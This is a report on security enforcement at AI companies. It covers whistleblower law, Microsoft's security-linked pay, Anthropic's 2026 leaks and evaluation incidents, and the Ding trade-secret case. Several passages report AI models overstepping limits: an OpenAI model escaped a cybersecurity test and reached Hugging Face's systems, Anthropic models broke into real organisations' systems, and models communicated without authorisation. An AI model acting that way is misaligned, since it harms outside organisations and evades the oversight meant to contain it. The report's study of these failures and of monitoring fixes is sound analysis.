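A written rule is the easiest of these for a company to produce. OpenAI's rule on personal gain plainly covers the bets, but its dispute with Aschenbrenner is about whether a line on AGI timelines was confidential. If a company defines "confidential" broadly enough, a manager can find a violation in almost anyone's sent email, so enforcement depends on whom the manager chooses to investigate.

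How OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things is therefore better evidence. If 20 researchers had sent similar documents to outsiders and OpenAI had dismissed only the one who had complained to the board, the dismissal would be hard to explain without the complaint. If OpenAI had also dismissed people for similar conduct who had never complained about anything, the memo would look much less important. Izmailov might be an example, since the reports of his dismissal do not connect him with any complaint to the board, but the public allegation against him is too vague to establish that he and Aschenbrenner did similar things.

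Independent review matters because investigators may answer to the managers the employee criticised. Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal a lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on whether the government should be involved in AGI, and asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked what he did in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

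Some of these questions could belong in a proper leak inquiry, since investigators want to know about motive, but they do not help establish whether a particular document contained secrets. They also show how a programme designed to find disloyal insiders can end up finding critics. A reviewer who reported to independent directors would have been better able to tell the two groups apart, and staff would have had more reason to trust the result.

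Timing is often the only evidence outsiders have. Aschenbrenner received a formal warning after his memo reached the board, and he says the memo was the reason. OpenAI dismissed him months later, after the dispute over the other document. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

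A short gap between a complaint and a dismissal makes retaliation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because an employee who expects to be in trouble has a reason to complain first so that any later penalty looks like revenge. A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation either, since a manager can wait six months before acting on a grudge. Companies could reduce suspicion by having someone outside the management chain approve any dismissal of a person who has recently raised a concern.

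### Which disclosures the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing for which an employer cannot legally retaliate. The United States has no general law protecting such reports by private-sector employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections cover only particular types of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports that somebody has broken the law. They give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

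California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects warnings about dangers to the public only when the risk is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues report as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated the act, which could include a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The protection against retaliation is aimed at staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

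The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report violations of the act. Employees are therefore better protected when they report that a company has neglected a legal duty than when they report a danger that no rule addresses.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill led by Senator Chuck Grassley, would go further than SB 53 on security. It covers any lapse that could allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. It also covers violations of federal law related to AI and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

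| Law or bill | Main reports it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the act | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Security lapses, federal violations and substantial dangers | Pending in the Senate |

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists, outside researchers or the general public.

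The bill would let a company keep most of its confidentiality rules. If it had been law when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo, a warning that foreign actors could steal model weights would have fit its definition of a security lapse almost perfectly. The bill would have protected him for sending that warning to his managers and probably to the board, although OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that an outside director doesn't "work for" the company. It would not have protected him for the document he sent to outside researchers.

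A court would then have had to decide how much the memo contributed to his dismissal. Under the bill's burdens of proof, which come from an aviation safety law, the employee has to show that the protected report was a contributing factor. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. If Aschenbrenner could have proved that OpenAI told him what he says it did, the company would have had great difficulty winning.

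Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and companies could not force employees into arbitration first. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill because they discourage staff from speaking to the government. The bill would still have done little for Kokotajlo if he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public.

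Suppose an engineer discovers that colleagues are approving each other's requests for model weights without reading them. She can report this to Congress, but she may want to copy the access logs to prove it, and the logs could help a thief. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so she might lose its protection if she copied thousands of files. Reporting the problem also would not excuse her if she had been approving requests without reading them herself. A company could make reporting easier by telling staff which officials they may contact and giving them a secure way to hand over evidence.

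Senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. It is still pending, and its prospects are uncertain. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. In June 2026, he and Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

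Other federal legislation could weaken protection for staff in California before it improves protection nationally. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that a House draft from June 2026 would override state laws on model development for three years, although it contains its own whistleblower protections. Its sponsors have since split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none had reached the House floor. Staff in California could therefore lose or gain protection, depending on which bills pass and in what form.

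Grassley's bill would not pay people for reporting security lapses, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can reward people who report securities fraud. At best, an AI employee who reported a lapse under the bill would end up no worse off. That may not be enough to persuade someone with several million dollars in unvested shares and a good relationship with their manager to report one.

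## Microsoft's link between security, performance reviews and pay

Since 2024, Microsoft has asked every employee to show in performance reviews what they have done for security, and the answer can affect their pay. This incentive is much broader than dismissal, which affects a few people after something has gone wrong. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. As a listed company, it must tell shareholders how it pays its top executives.

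### Two intrusions and a critical review

In May and June 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into Microsoft Exchange Online email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people, including the Commerce Secretary, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

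The hackers forged login tokens with a stolen signing key, which Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open government and business accounts too. Microsoft learned of the intrusion when the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail. Nine months later it still did not know how the group had obtained the key. (One of its 46 hypotheses was that an insider stole it.)

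In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, by a group it calls Midnight Blizzard. The Russian state-backed hackers reached Microsoft's source code and internal systems, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts*.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It found that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, lacked controls that other cloud providers had, and taken months to correct a public statement about the cause of the 2023 intrusion. The Board recommended that the chief executive hold senior officers accountable for carrying out a reform plan, and that the company consider delaying new features in the meantime.

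Most of these failures concern how managers set priorities. An engineer can follow every rule and still be unable to retire an old key if her managers have postponed the project. The findings therefore give stronger support for tying executives' pay to security than for tying every employee's.

### How security enters a performance review

Microsoft's *Security above all else*, a May 2024 announcement, promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress against security plans and milestones. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that security would also feature in every employee's reviews. An internal memo from Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer, then explained the policy to staff. The Verge obtained the memo, and Verdict and TechSpot summarised it. (Whoever passed it on may have had an awkward review.)

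Together, these accounts describe four steps:

1. Each employee sets a "Security Core Priority" in Connect, Microsoft's system of performance conversations.
2. The employee records what they have done for security. Technical staff have to consider security from the start of a design.
3. The employee discusses this record with a manager, twice a year.
4. Microsoft considers it in annual bonus and pay decisions.

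Microsoft has publicly confirmed the link to pay, but the evidence for a link to promotions is The Verge's account of an internal FAQ. According to Verdict, the FAQ implies that failing to prioritise security could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. None of these accounts says what share of an ordinary employee's bonus depends on security or how managers should score it.

The Security Core Priority mainly rewards effort, so someone who breaks no rules but does nothing more could score badly. A manager could presumably also use the review to penalize a shortcut that doesn't merit a formal disciplinary case. That would give the company a penalty stronger than a conversation but milder than dismissal, though two managers might treat the same shortcut quite differently.

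### What executives stand to gain or lose

In fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 June 2024, Microsoft's executive bonuses had no separate security category. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2024) reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, qualified for a cash bonus of $10.66 million. He asked the board to reduce it in recognition of his personal accountability for security, and the board awarded him $5.2 million. His total pay was still $79.1 million, about 6% less than it would have been without the reduction.

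Nadella gave up a large sum, but he would have received the full amount under the usual formula if he had not asked for a reduction. Microsoft's directors had scored his operational performance at 151.67% of target for the same year in which the government panel called the company's security culture inadequate.

For fiscal 2025, Microsoft added a security category that makes up 10% of Nadella's cash bonus. The independent directors decide his score. The table shows the share of his target pay that depended on each measure, calculated from the weights in Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting.

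| Measure, fiscal 2025 | Form of pay | Value at target |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Cash | $0.75 million |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | Cash | $0.75 million |
| Culture | Cash | $0.75 million |
| Company revenue and operating income | Cash | $5.25 million |
| Growth in Xbox content and services revenue | Shares | $7.5 million |
| Growth in other consumer services revenue | Shares | $7.5 million |
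| Growth in Azure revenue | Shares | $17.5 million |
| Growth in other business cloud revenue | Shares | $17.5 million |

Ten times as much of Nadella's target pay depended on Xbox growth as on security. A serious breach could also reduce his share awards, which depend partly on Microsoft's shareholder returns, but only if customers or investors reacted strongly enough.

The directors gave Nadella a score of 140% for security, out of a possible 200%. This was the lowest of his three operational scores and was worth $1.05 million. His cash bonus totaled $9.555 million, and Windows Central put his total pay at $96.5 million. A score of zero for security would have cut his total pay by about 1%.

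Shareholders cannot easily check whether 140% was generous. Microsoft publishes the threshold, target, maximum and result for revenue and operating income, but for security it lists achievements. These include dedicating the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its Secure Future Initiative, the company-wide security programme, and providing cybersecurity help to more than 700 rural hospitals, which does little to protect Microsoft's signing keys.

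Security counts for more in the bonuses of Nadella's senior colleagues. According to HR Brew, it makes up a third of each senior leader's individual evaluation from July 2024. That evaluation determines half of the cash bonus for the other executives named in the proxy statement, so security determines about 17% of the bonus. For Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that comes to roughly $417,000 at target, compared with a target share award of $19.5 million. Microsoft's compensation committee decides these executives' scores.

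The committee can also recover incentive pay from an executive who committed, knew about or was wilfully blind to a significant legal or compliance violation. This power could help deter executives from hiding a breach that the law required them to report. It would be harder to use against an executive who had merely underfunded security.

Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) page provides the 2026 proxy statement for the 8 December meeting. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, citing The Seattle Times, reports that Nadella received $90.6 million for fiscal 2026, including a $10.3 million cash bonus. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that the fall in his total pay reflected weaker Xbox revenue.

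Neither article gives his security score, and it cannot be worked out from the bonus. The bonus rose by about $745,000. If the target and weights stayed the same, raising the security score from 140% to the maximum would have added only $450,000, so at least one other score must have risen.

### Results and what caused them

Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* summarises Microsoft's April 2025 progress report. The company said that 99% of employees had completed its Security Foundations and Trust Code courses, and that 50,000 had taken part in its Security Academy. These figures measure participation in training, not whether employees follow secure practices afterwards.

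The engineering changes are better evidence of improved security. In November 2024 Microsoft moved 28,000 high-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops, which should make it harder for an attacker to get from a compromised laptop to sensitive systems. But Microsoft had tagged only 20% of its own internet addresses for a project to divide its network into smaller parts, and it was still working on protecting signing keys, the kind of asset Storm-0558 had used.

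Microsoft also said that new policies, detection models and investigation methods had helped stop $4 billion in attempted fraud. This figure is closer to an outcome, but it doesn't measure whether staff follow security rules. Better measures would be how often employees share logins, how quickly they report mistakes, and how many staged attacks succeed.

The engineering work is also hard to credit to the pay link. By May 2024, before the Security Core Priority existed, Microsoft had removed 730,000 apps that were outdated or below its security standards. It had also enforced multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, across more than a million of its internal cloud environments. Later improvements had several possible causes: the government's criticism, weekly reviews by top executives, quarterly reviews by the board, and the thousands of engineers Microsoft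 had assigned to the work. Microsoft moved the 28,000 users to locked-down desktops itself, so they did not switch in the hope of a bonus.

The executive bonuses may have encouraged managers to provide those engineers, but Congress and customers were also pressing the same managers. Course completion is the figure that performance reviews could most plausibly have raised, but a company can get nearly everyone through a course without them by making it compulsory and sending enough reminders.

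Microsoft applied the Security Core Priority to all staff, which left no comparison group for judging its effect. If the company had introduced the policy in some divisions a year before the others, and those divisions had then removed unused accounts much faster than the rest, the reviews would have been a likely reason.

### Problems with the design

A duty that applies to everyone can easily become a formality. Suppose all ten of a manager's employees write that they completed their training and took security seriously. The manager has little reason to check which of them meant it. If all ten then get the same score, the policy doesn't affect their relative pay.

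Microsoft anticipated this objection. In the memo, as quoted by TechSpot, Hogan says the priority is "not a check-the-box compliance exercise" and describes it as a way to recognise people for their impact. Managers will follow that intention only if they have the time and evidence to tell good security work from a well-written account of it.

Security work is also hard for managers to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good security score adds $2,000 to an engineer's bonus. An hour spent preparing a talk on security raises her chance of a good score by ten percentage points, so it is worth $200. An hour spent deleting old accounts raises her chance by only one point, or $20, because her manager will probably never hear about it. She therefore has ten times as much financial reason to prepare the talk, even though the old accounts may be the greater danger.

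Paying teams a bonus for each year without a serious incident would avoid this problem but reward luck. Suppose a careful team has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless team has a 6% chance. Among 100 teams of each kind, about 98 careful teams and 94 careless ones would get through the year without one, so almost half of the bonuses would go to careless teams.

Patrick Niemann of the consulting firm EY told HR Brew that a company might reward an executive for having no cyber incidents and only later discover that attackers had got in. Microsoft's executives would have seemed to deserve such a bonus in fiscal 2022, when a signing key that the company should have retired was still in use. Companies could hold back part of the bonus for several years to give hidden problems more time to surface.

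Incident counts can also include events that staff had little power to prevent. The July 2024 outage began with a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a separate security company. TechSpot suggested that the outage showed Microsoft had more work to do, but it would be a poor reason to cut a Microsoft engineer's bonus.

Microsoft would probably do better to score work that staff control, such as how quickly a team fixes known flaws or removes access that people no longer need. It has already defined security standards for its engineering work and said it would measure whether teams follow them. It also promotes "paved paths", tested ways of building software that should make the secure option easier to use. These reduce the benefit of taking a shortcut, and they work even if a manager never reads the review. The locked-down desktops should be easy to use too, and Computer Weekly reports that Microsoft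 is trying to make them more pleasant.

In her memo, Hogan tells staff to "speak up", and a manager could reasonably credit someone who reports a weakness in a colleague's system. But staff may be less willing to report their own mistakes if they expect a worse review and a lower bonus. Microsoft could reassure them by promising that honest mistakes they report promptly will never lower a security score.

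### Pay links at other companies

Other companies linked executive pay to security before Microsoft did. An EY analysis cited by HR Brew found that 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed cybersecurity or privacy as a consideration in executive pay as of 2023, up from none in 2018. It was usually one of many non-financial factors. Microsoft's plan is more ambitious because it extends the link to all staff, and it differs from the approach of banks that deduct pay for a specific breach.

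Other AI developers may have similar policies that outsiders haven't seen. Private companies generally don't have to publish proxy statements, and the details of Microsoft's staff reviews became public largely because someone gave The Verge a memo. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe safeguards in their safety frameworks, but readers can learn little from these about how the companies set bonuses. In 2026, Anthropic's teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, which is an incentive that doesn't involve money. Such criteria are probably easier to verify than an employee's account of their own diligence, and some engineers may care about them more than a slightly larger bonus.

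An AI company that copied Microsoft would have to decide which part of pay should depend on security. For an employee with several million dollars in shares, a security score that affects only the cash bonus could make as little difference to total pay as it did for Nadella. Tying share awards to security would create a stronger incentive, but after OpenAI's exit agreements, staff would reasonably want to know who decides the score and how they can appeal.

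## How Anthropic handled security errors by its own staff in 2026

Staff learn more about how a company treats honest mistakes from what happens to a colleague who makes one than from a promise of leniency. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff accidentally made public the source code of one of the company's most popular products. The product's creator said that Anthropic had fired nobody and that the process was at fault. Five days before the leak, the press had revealed that the company had left thousands of unpublished files open to the public. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

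These events are a rare public example of blameless review at an AI developer. Anthropic has published much more about what failed than about what happened to the people involved.

### Two leaks in one week

On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system behind Anthropic's website. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to do so for some documents. Many of the files were unused banners and logos. Others described Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet released, and a private retreat for European chief executives.

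According to Fortune (2026), after the magazine told Anthropic about the problem, the company blocked the public from searching the store or retrieving documents from it. A spokesperson blamed "human error" in the system's configuration and said the drafts did not involve customer data or the company's core infrastructure.

On 31 March a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, on npm, a public library where developers share software. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links finished software back to the code programmers wrote. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* puts the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The leak did not include model weights, but competitors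 could study how the tool directs the model.

Within hours, people had copied the leaked code to several public sites. Anthropic sent copyright takedown requests for thousands of copies, according to Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the release process had a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". His team automated more of the process and planned to have Claude check the results.

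In both cases, material became public because someone failed to do something. Making files private by default is safer, because a file then stays private if an employee forgets about it.

### What Anthropic said about blame

Cherny said "no one was fired" over the Claude Code leak and called it "an honest mistake". In a post quoted in ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, he wrote that such a failure is "never an individual's fault" and blamed "the process, the culture, or the infra". He also said the company still fully trusted the person involved, according to Lean Blog (2026), a management blog.

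This rules out dismissal but not a warning or a smaller bonus, though either would fit poorly with full trust. Cherny's posts were about one team's error and do not establish a company-wide policy. In its statement to Fortune about the Mythos drafts, Anthropic explained the cause but did not say how it treated whoever had configured the system.

Cherny presumably meant "never an individual's fault" to cover honest mistakes, not an employee selling the code to a competitor. But Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, doubted that this was an honest mistake. He told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them.

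Paz also said that the usual process of multiple checks did not seem to be in place. The two criticisms imply that different people were at fault. If an engineer skipped a check that her colleagues always performed, a just culture would allow some penalty. If there was no check to skip, the people who designed the release process are more responsible than the person who ran it. Anthropic could probably determine which happened from its release records.

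### Who was responsible for the misconfigured evaluations?

Responsibility for the errors behind the July disclosure is harder to assign. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic thought the environment had no internet connection, but it did. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the connection.

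Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked the connection before testing began or read the logs more thoroughly afterwards. Citing "a blameless postmortem culture", it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to fix problems, since Anthropic can change its own procedures without waiting for Irregular to accept fault. But the statement is about the companies and doesn't establish what either one expected of particular employees.

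Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, had identified three incidents by 24 July, and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April. In August, while assembling material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents, staff found records of a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic disclosed it in September.

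The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, while the first three took about a day to find once somebody looked. Fear of punishment would not have made anyone report them sooner, because apparently nobody knew about them. Anthropic lacked a person or program whose job was to look for them.

In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, US Representative Casar (2026) asked whether the company or Irregular had collected network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He complained that Anthropic had not answered when he first asked in August.

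A blameless review also has to establish who, if anyone, had the job of reading the logs, which is different from punishing them for how they did it. If nobody had the job, the company should assign it to someone. If an engineer had the job and skipped it for months because it was dull, she was taking a shortcut, and her manager should at least have a serious conversation with her.

Anthropic wrote in a later post, published on 31 August, that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. This suggests that the company chose how much to check, in which case responsibility would lie more with managers than with an individual who neglected a duty.

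Anthropic has also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless, and that its pre-release testing had not revealed the risk of such severe misbehaviour. Any inquiry into staff decisions therefore has to include the people who trained and tested the models, as well as those who arranged the evaluations.

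### What Anthropic changed

In the August post, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a monitor that can block a dangerous action, end the test and alert a person. Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now verify their environments before every evaluation. Anthropic is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

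All of these make a forgotten step less dangerous, but none is a sanction, and the post does not mention discipline. Partners do face a consequence, because Anthropic requires them to follow its practices in order to run such tests.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move of about 150 product engineers to security and related work as news from the same post, but the move was part of the April security effort. Most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work by early summer, before the July disclosures. The effort started within days of the two leaks, but Anthropic gives other reasons for it, chiefly that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that the company's internal use of AI agents had outgrown its controls.

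Whatever prompted the effort, product teams paused most new features for it, so engineers who had done nothing wrong had to put aside their projects. A company can impose consequences for weak security without blaming anyone, though those consequences may fall on people who did not cause the problem.

The post also describes a different kind of staff error, in which human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. The warnings concerned faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It says that by spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, which would tempt reviewers to hurry.

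Records for each reviewer would help here. If all reviewers wrongly dismiss about 10% of warnings, the workload or the criteria are probably at fault. If one reviewer wrongly dismisses 40% and the rest 5% on similar cases, a manager should find out why. That reviewer may be poorly trained or may not be reading the warnings.

### OpenAI's account of its own failure

OpenAI's report on the July breach of Hugging Face raises a different problem of staff responsibility. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. Anthropic, by contrast, said that nobody there had noticed anything to report. The OpenAI team may have feared blame, failed to see why the behaviour mattered, or assumed someone else was dealing with it. A promise not to punish people would help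 only if the team had feared blame. The measures Casar mentions, quarantining the model and putting a large training run on hold, restrict OpenAI's models and projects and do not show whether it held any employee responsible.

### The case for blameless review

Anthropic's 2026 errors provide little evidence on whether staff report their mistakes sooner when they do not fear punishment. The company acted on the Mythos drafts after a journalist called. An outside researcher found the source code, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review of the evaluations. No employee is known to have noticed any of these mistakes and had to decide whether to report it.

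Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and corrected its July explanation, which is some evidence of candour. But the company was about to give METR the records, so METR might well have found the incident anyway.

An automated check can prevent more leaks than fear of punishment. Suppose, hypothetically, that a team publishes 300 releases a year and gets a manual step wrong once in every 500, leaking its code each time. It will have a leak about once every 20 months. If fear of punishment halves the error rate, a leak will happen about once every 40 months. If an automated check catches 95% of the errors, a leak will happen about once every 33 years. Firing the person who made the latest mistake would leave the manual step in place, so their replacement could make the same mistake.

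Cherny's remedy also avoids slowing people down, since he said the answer was to find ways to go faster "rather than introducing more process". Unlike extra approvals, a quick automatic check would not make shortcuts more tempting. Using Claude as a checker is less certain to work because an AI model can also miss things, so a simple rule that blocks any package containing a source map would be a useful addition. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* puts the offending file at 60 megabytes, so it was not hard to spot.

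Lean Blog defends Anthropic's leniency with a story about Thomas Watson of IBM, who supposedly declined to fire an employee after a $600,000 mistake because Watson had just spent $600,000 training him. What the employee learned is less useful if the company then automates the step he got wrong. But he may still know where the rest of the process is weak, and he is more likely to say so if he keeps his job.

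### The case against it

Critics can point out that an early version of Claude Code also exposed its source code in February 2025, about 13 months earlier. Nolan describes the two leaks as similar. People choose how carefully to check their work, and personal consequences might make them more careful.

Anthropic can fairly be criticized for whatever it did after the first leak, since the leak happened again, but the repeat is weaker evidence that punishment would have worked. A different employee may have made the second mistake, at a different step, and Anthropic may have handled the first mistake more harshly than the second. The leaks of 26 and 31 March are even weaker evidence about the effects of leniency, because they involved different systems and five days is hardly long enough for staff to conclude that carelessness goes unpunished.

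The argument for imposing consequences on managers is stronger. After February 2025, they had reason to know that a release could expose the tool's source code. Cherny said that the manual step "should have been better automated". If managers can postpone that work for a year and then blame "the process", they have little reason to do it sooner. A company could protect the person who made the mistake while asking the manager who owned the process why a known weakness was still there. The manager might have a good answer, such as that the team fixed the cause of the first leak and the second had a different cause.

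Public leniency also affects what other staff expect. An Anthropic engineer who sends a file to the wrong place now knows that a colleague made a far more embarrassing mistake and kept both the job and the company's trust. That should encourage her to report her own mistake. But she learns nothing from that case about how Anthropic treats shortcuts, and if staff never hear of a penalty for those, some may assume there isn't one. The company could share anonymised examples internally to show staff which conduct it penalises.

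### Evidence that would settle more of this

Anthropic could learn a good deal from records it probably already has:

| Evidence | Favours blameless review | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat rate | The same error becomes rarer per release after a review | Teams keep making it |
| Time to report | Staff report errors within hours of noticing them | Staff notice errors and wait |
| Who finds errors | Staff find most of them first | Outsiders still find most of them |
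| Fixes | Teams complete the promised fixes on time | Fixes stay on a list until the next leak |

Like a count of flagged staff, the number of reports would be misleading on its own, because a rise could mean more honesty or more carelessness. If the number of errors discovered by outsiders falls from five to two over the same period, more honesty is the likelier explanation, though with numbers this small it could still be luck. It would also help to know whether people who admitted mistakes later got smaller bonuses or fewer promotions than their colleagues, since a company can penalize people without firing them.

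METR may be able to get some of this information. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents lets it speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments of incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's staff could ask the people who ran the evaluations what they were supposed to check, and whether they would have felt safe reporting that they hadn't checked it.

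## Lawsuits, prosecutions and rival job offers when AI staff leave

Dismissal is usually the harshest penalty a company can impose without going to court, and it hurts much less if another company wants the person. AI researchers are in such demand that someone fired over a breach may have a new job within days. The former employer can sue or ask prosecutors to bring charges, but both take time, and the information may already have leaked by then.

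### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded that information to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors at first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

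Around June 2022 Ding was also in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding told Google about neither company. While Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be in the office.

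According to the original indictment, Google questioned Ding in December 2023 about some recent uploads, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found his earlier uploads, the first made about 19 months before, only after learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at a Beijing investor conference. He had also downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google.

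Federal agents arrested Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024). Prosecutors later added charges, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

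On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Chhabria called the theft "systematic, brazen" and exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which he thought too lenient. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

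The jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, with maximum prison terms totaling 175 years. He was sentenced to less than one year, more than four years after his first upload. An engineer considering a similar theft would have little reason to fear the maximum, though a conviction also brings legal bills and makes it much harder to find work.

In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), almost three years after he downloaded the files.

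### What prosecutors have to prove

Information counts as a trade secret under US federal law only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because the public doesn't know it. To convict someone of stealing one, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly took, copied or passed on the secret without permission, meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison per count.

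To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). Helping a foreign company is not enough by itself, and the espionage case against Ding failed on this point. Chhabria ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding "knew or intended" between May 2022 and April 2023 that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme, but only later in 2023.

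Most of the breaches that a security team deals with would fail these tests:

| Breach | Trade-secret theft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee types his password into a fake login page | No | He did not mean to give anything away |
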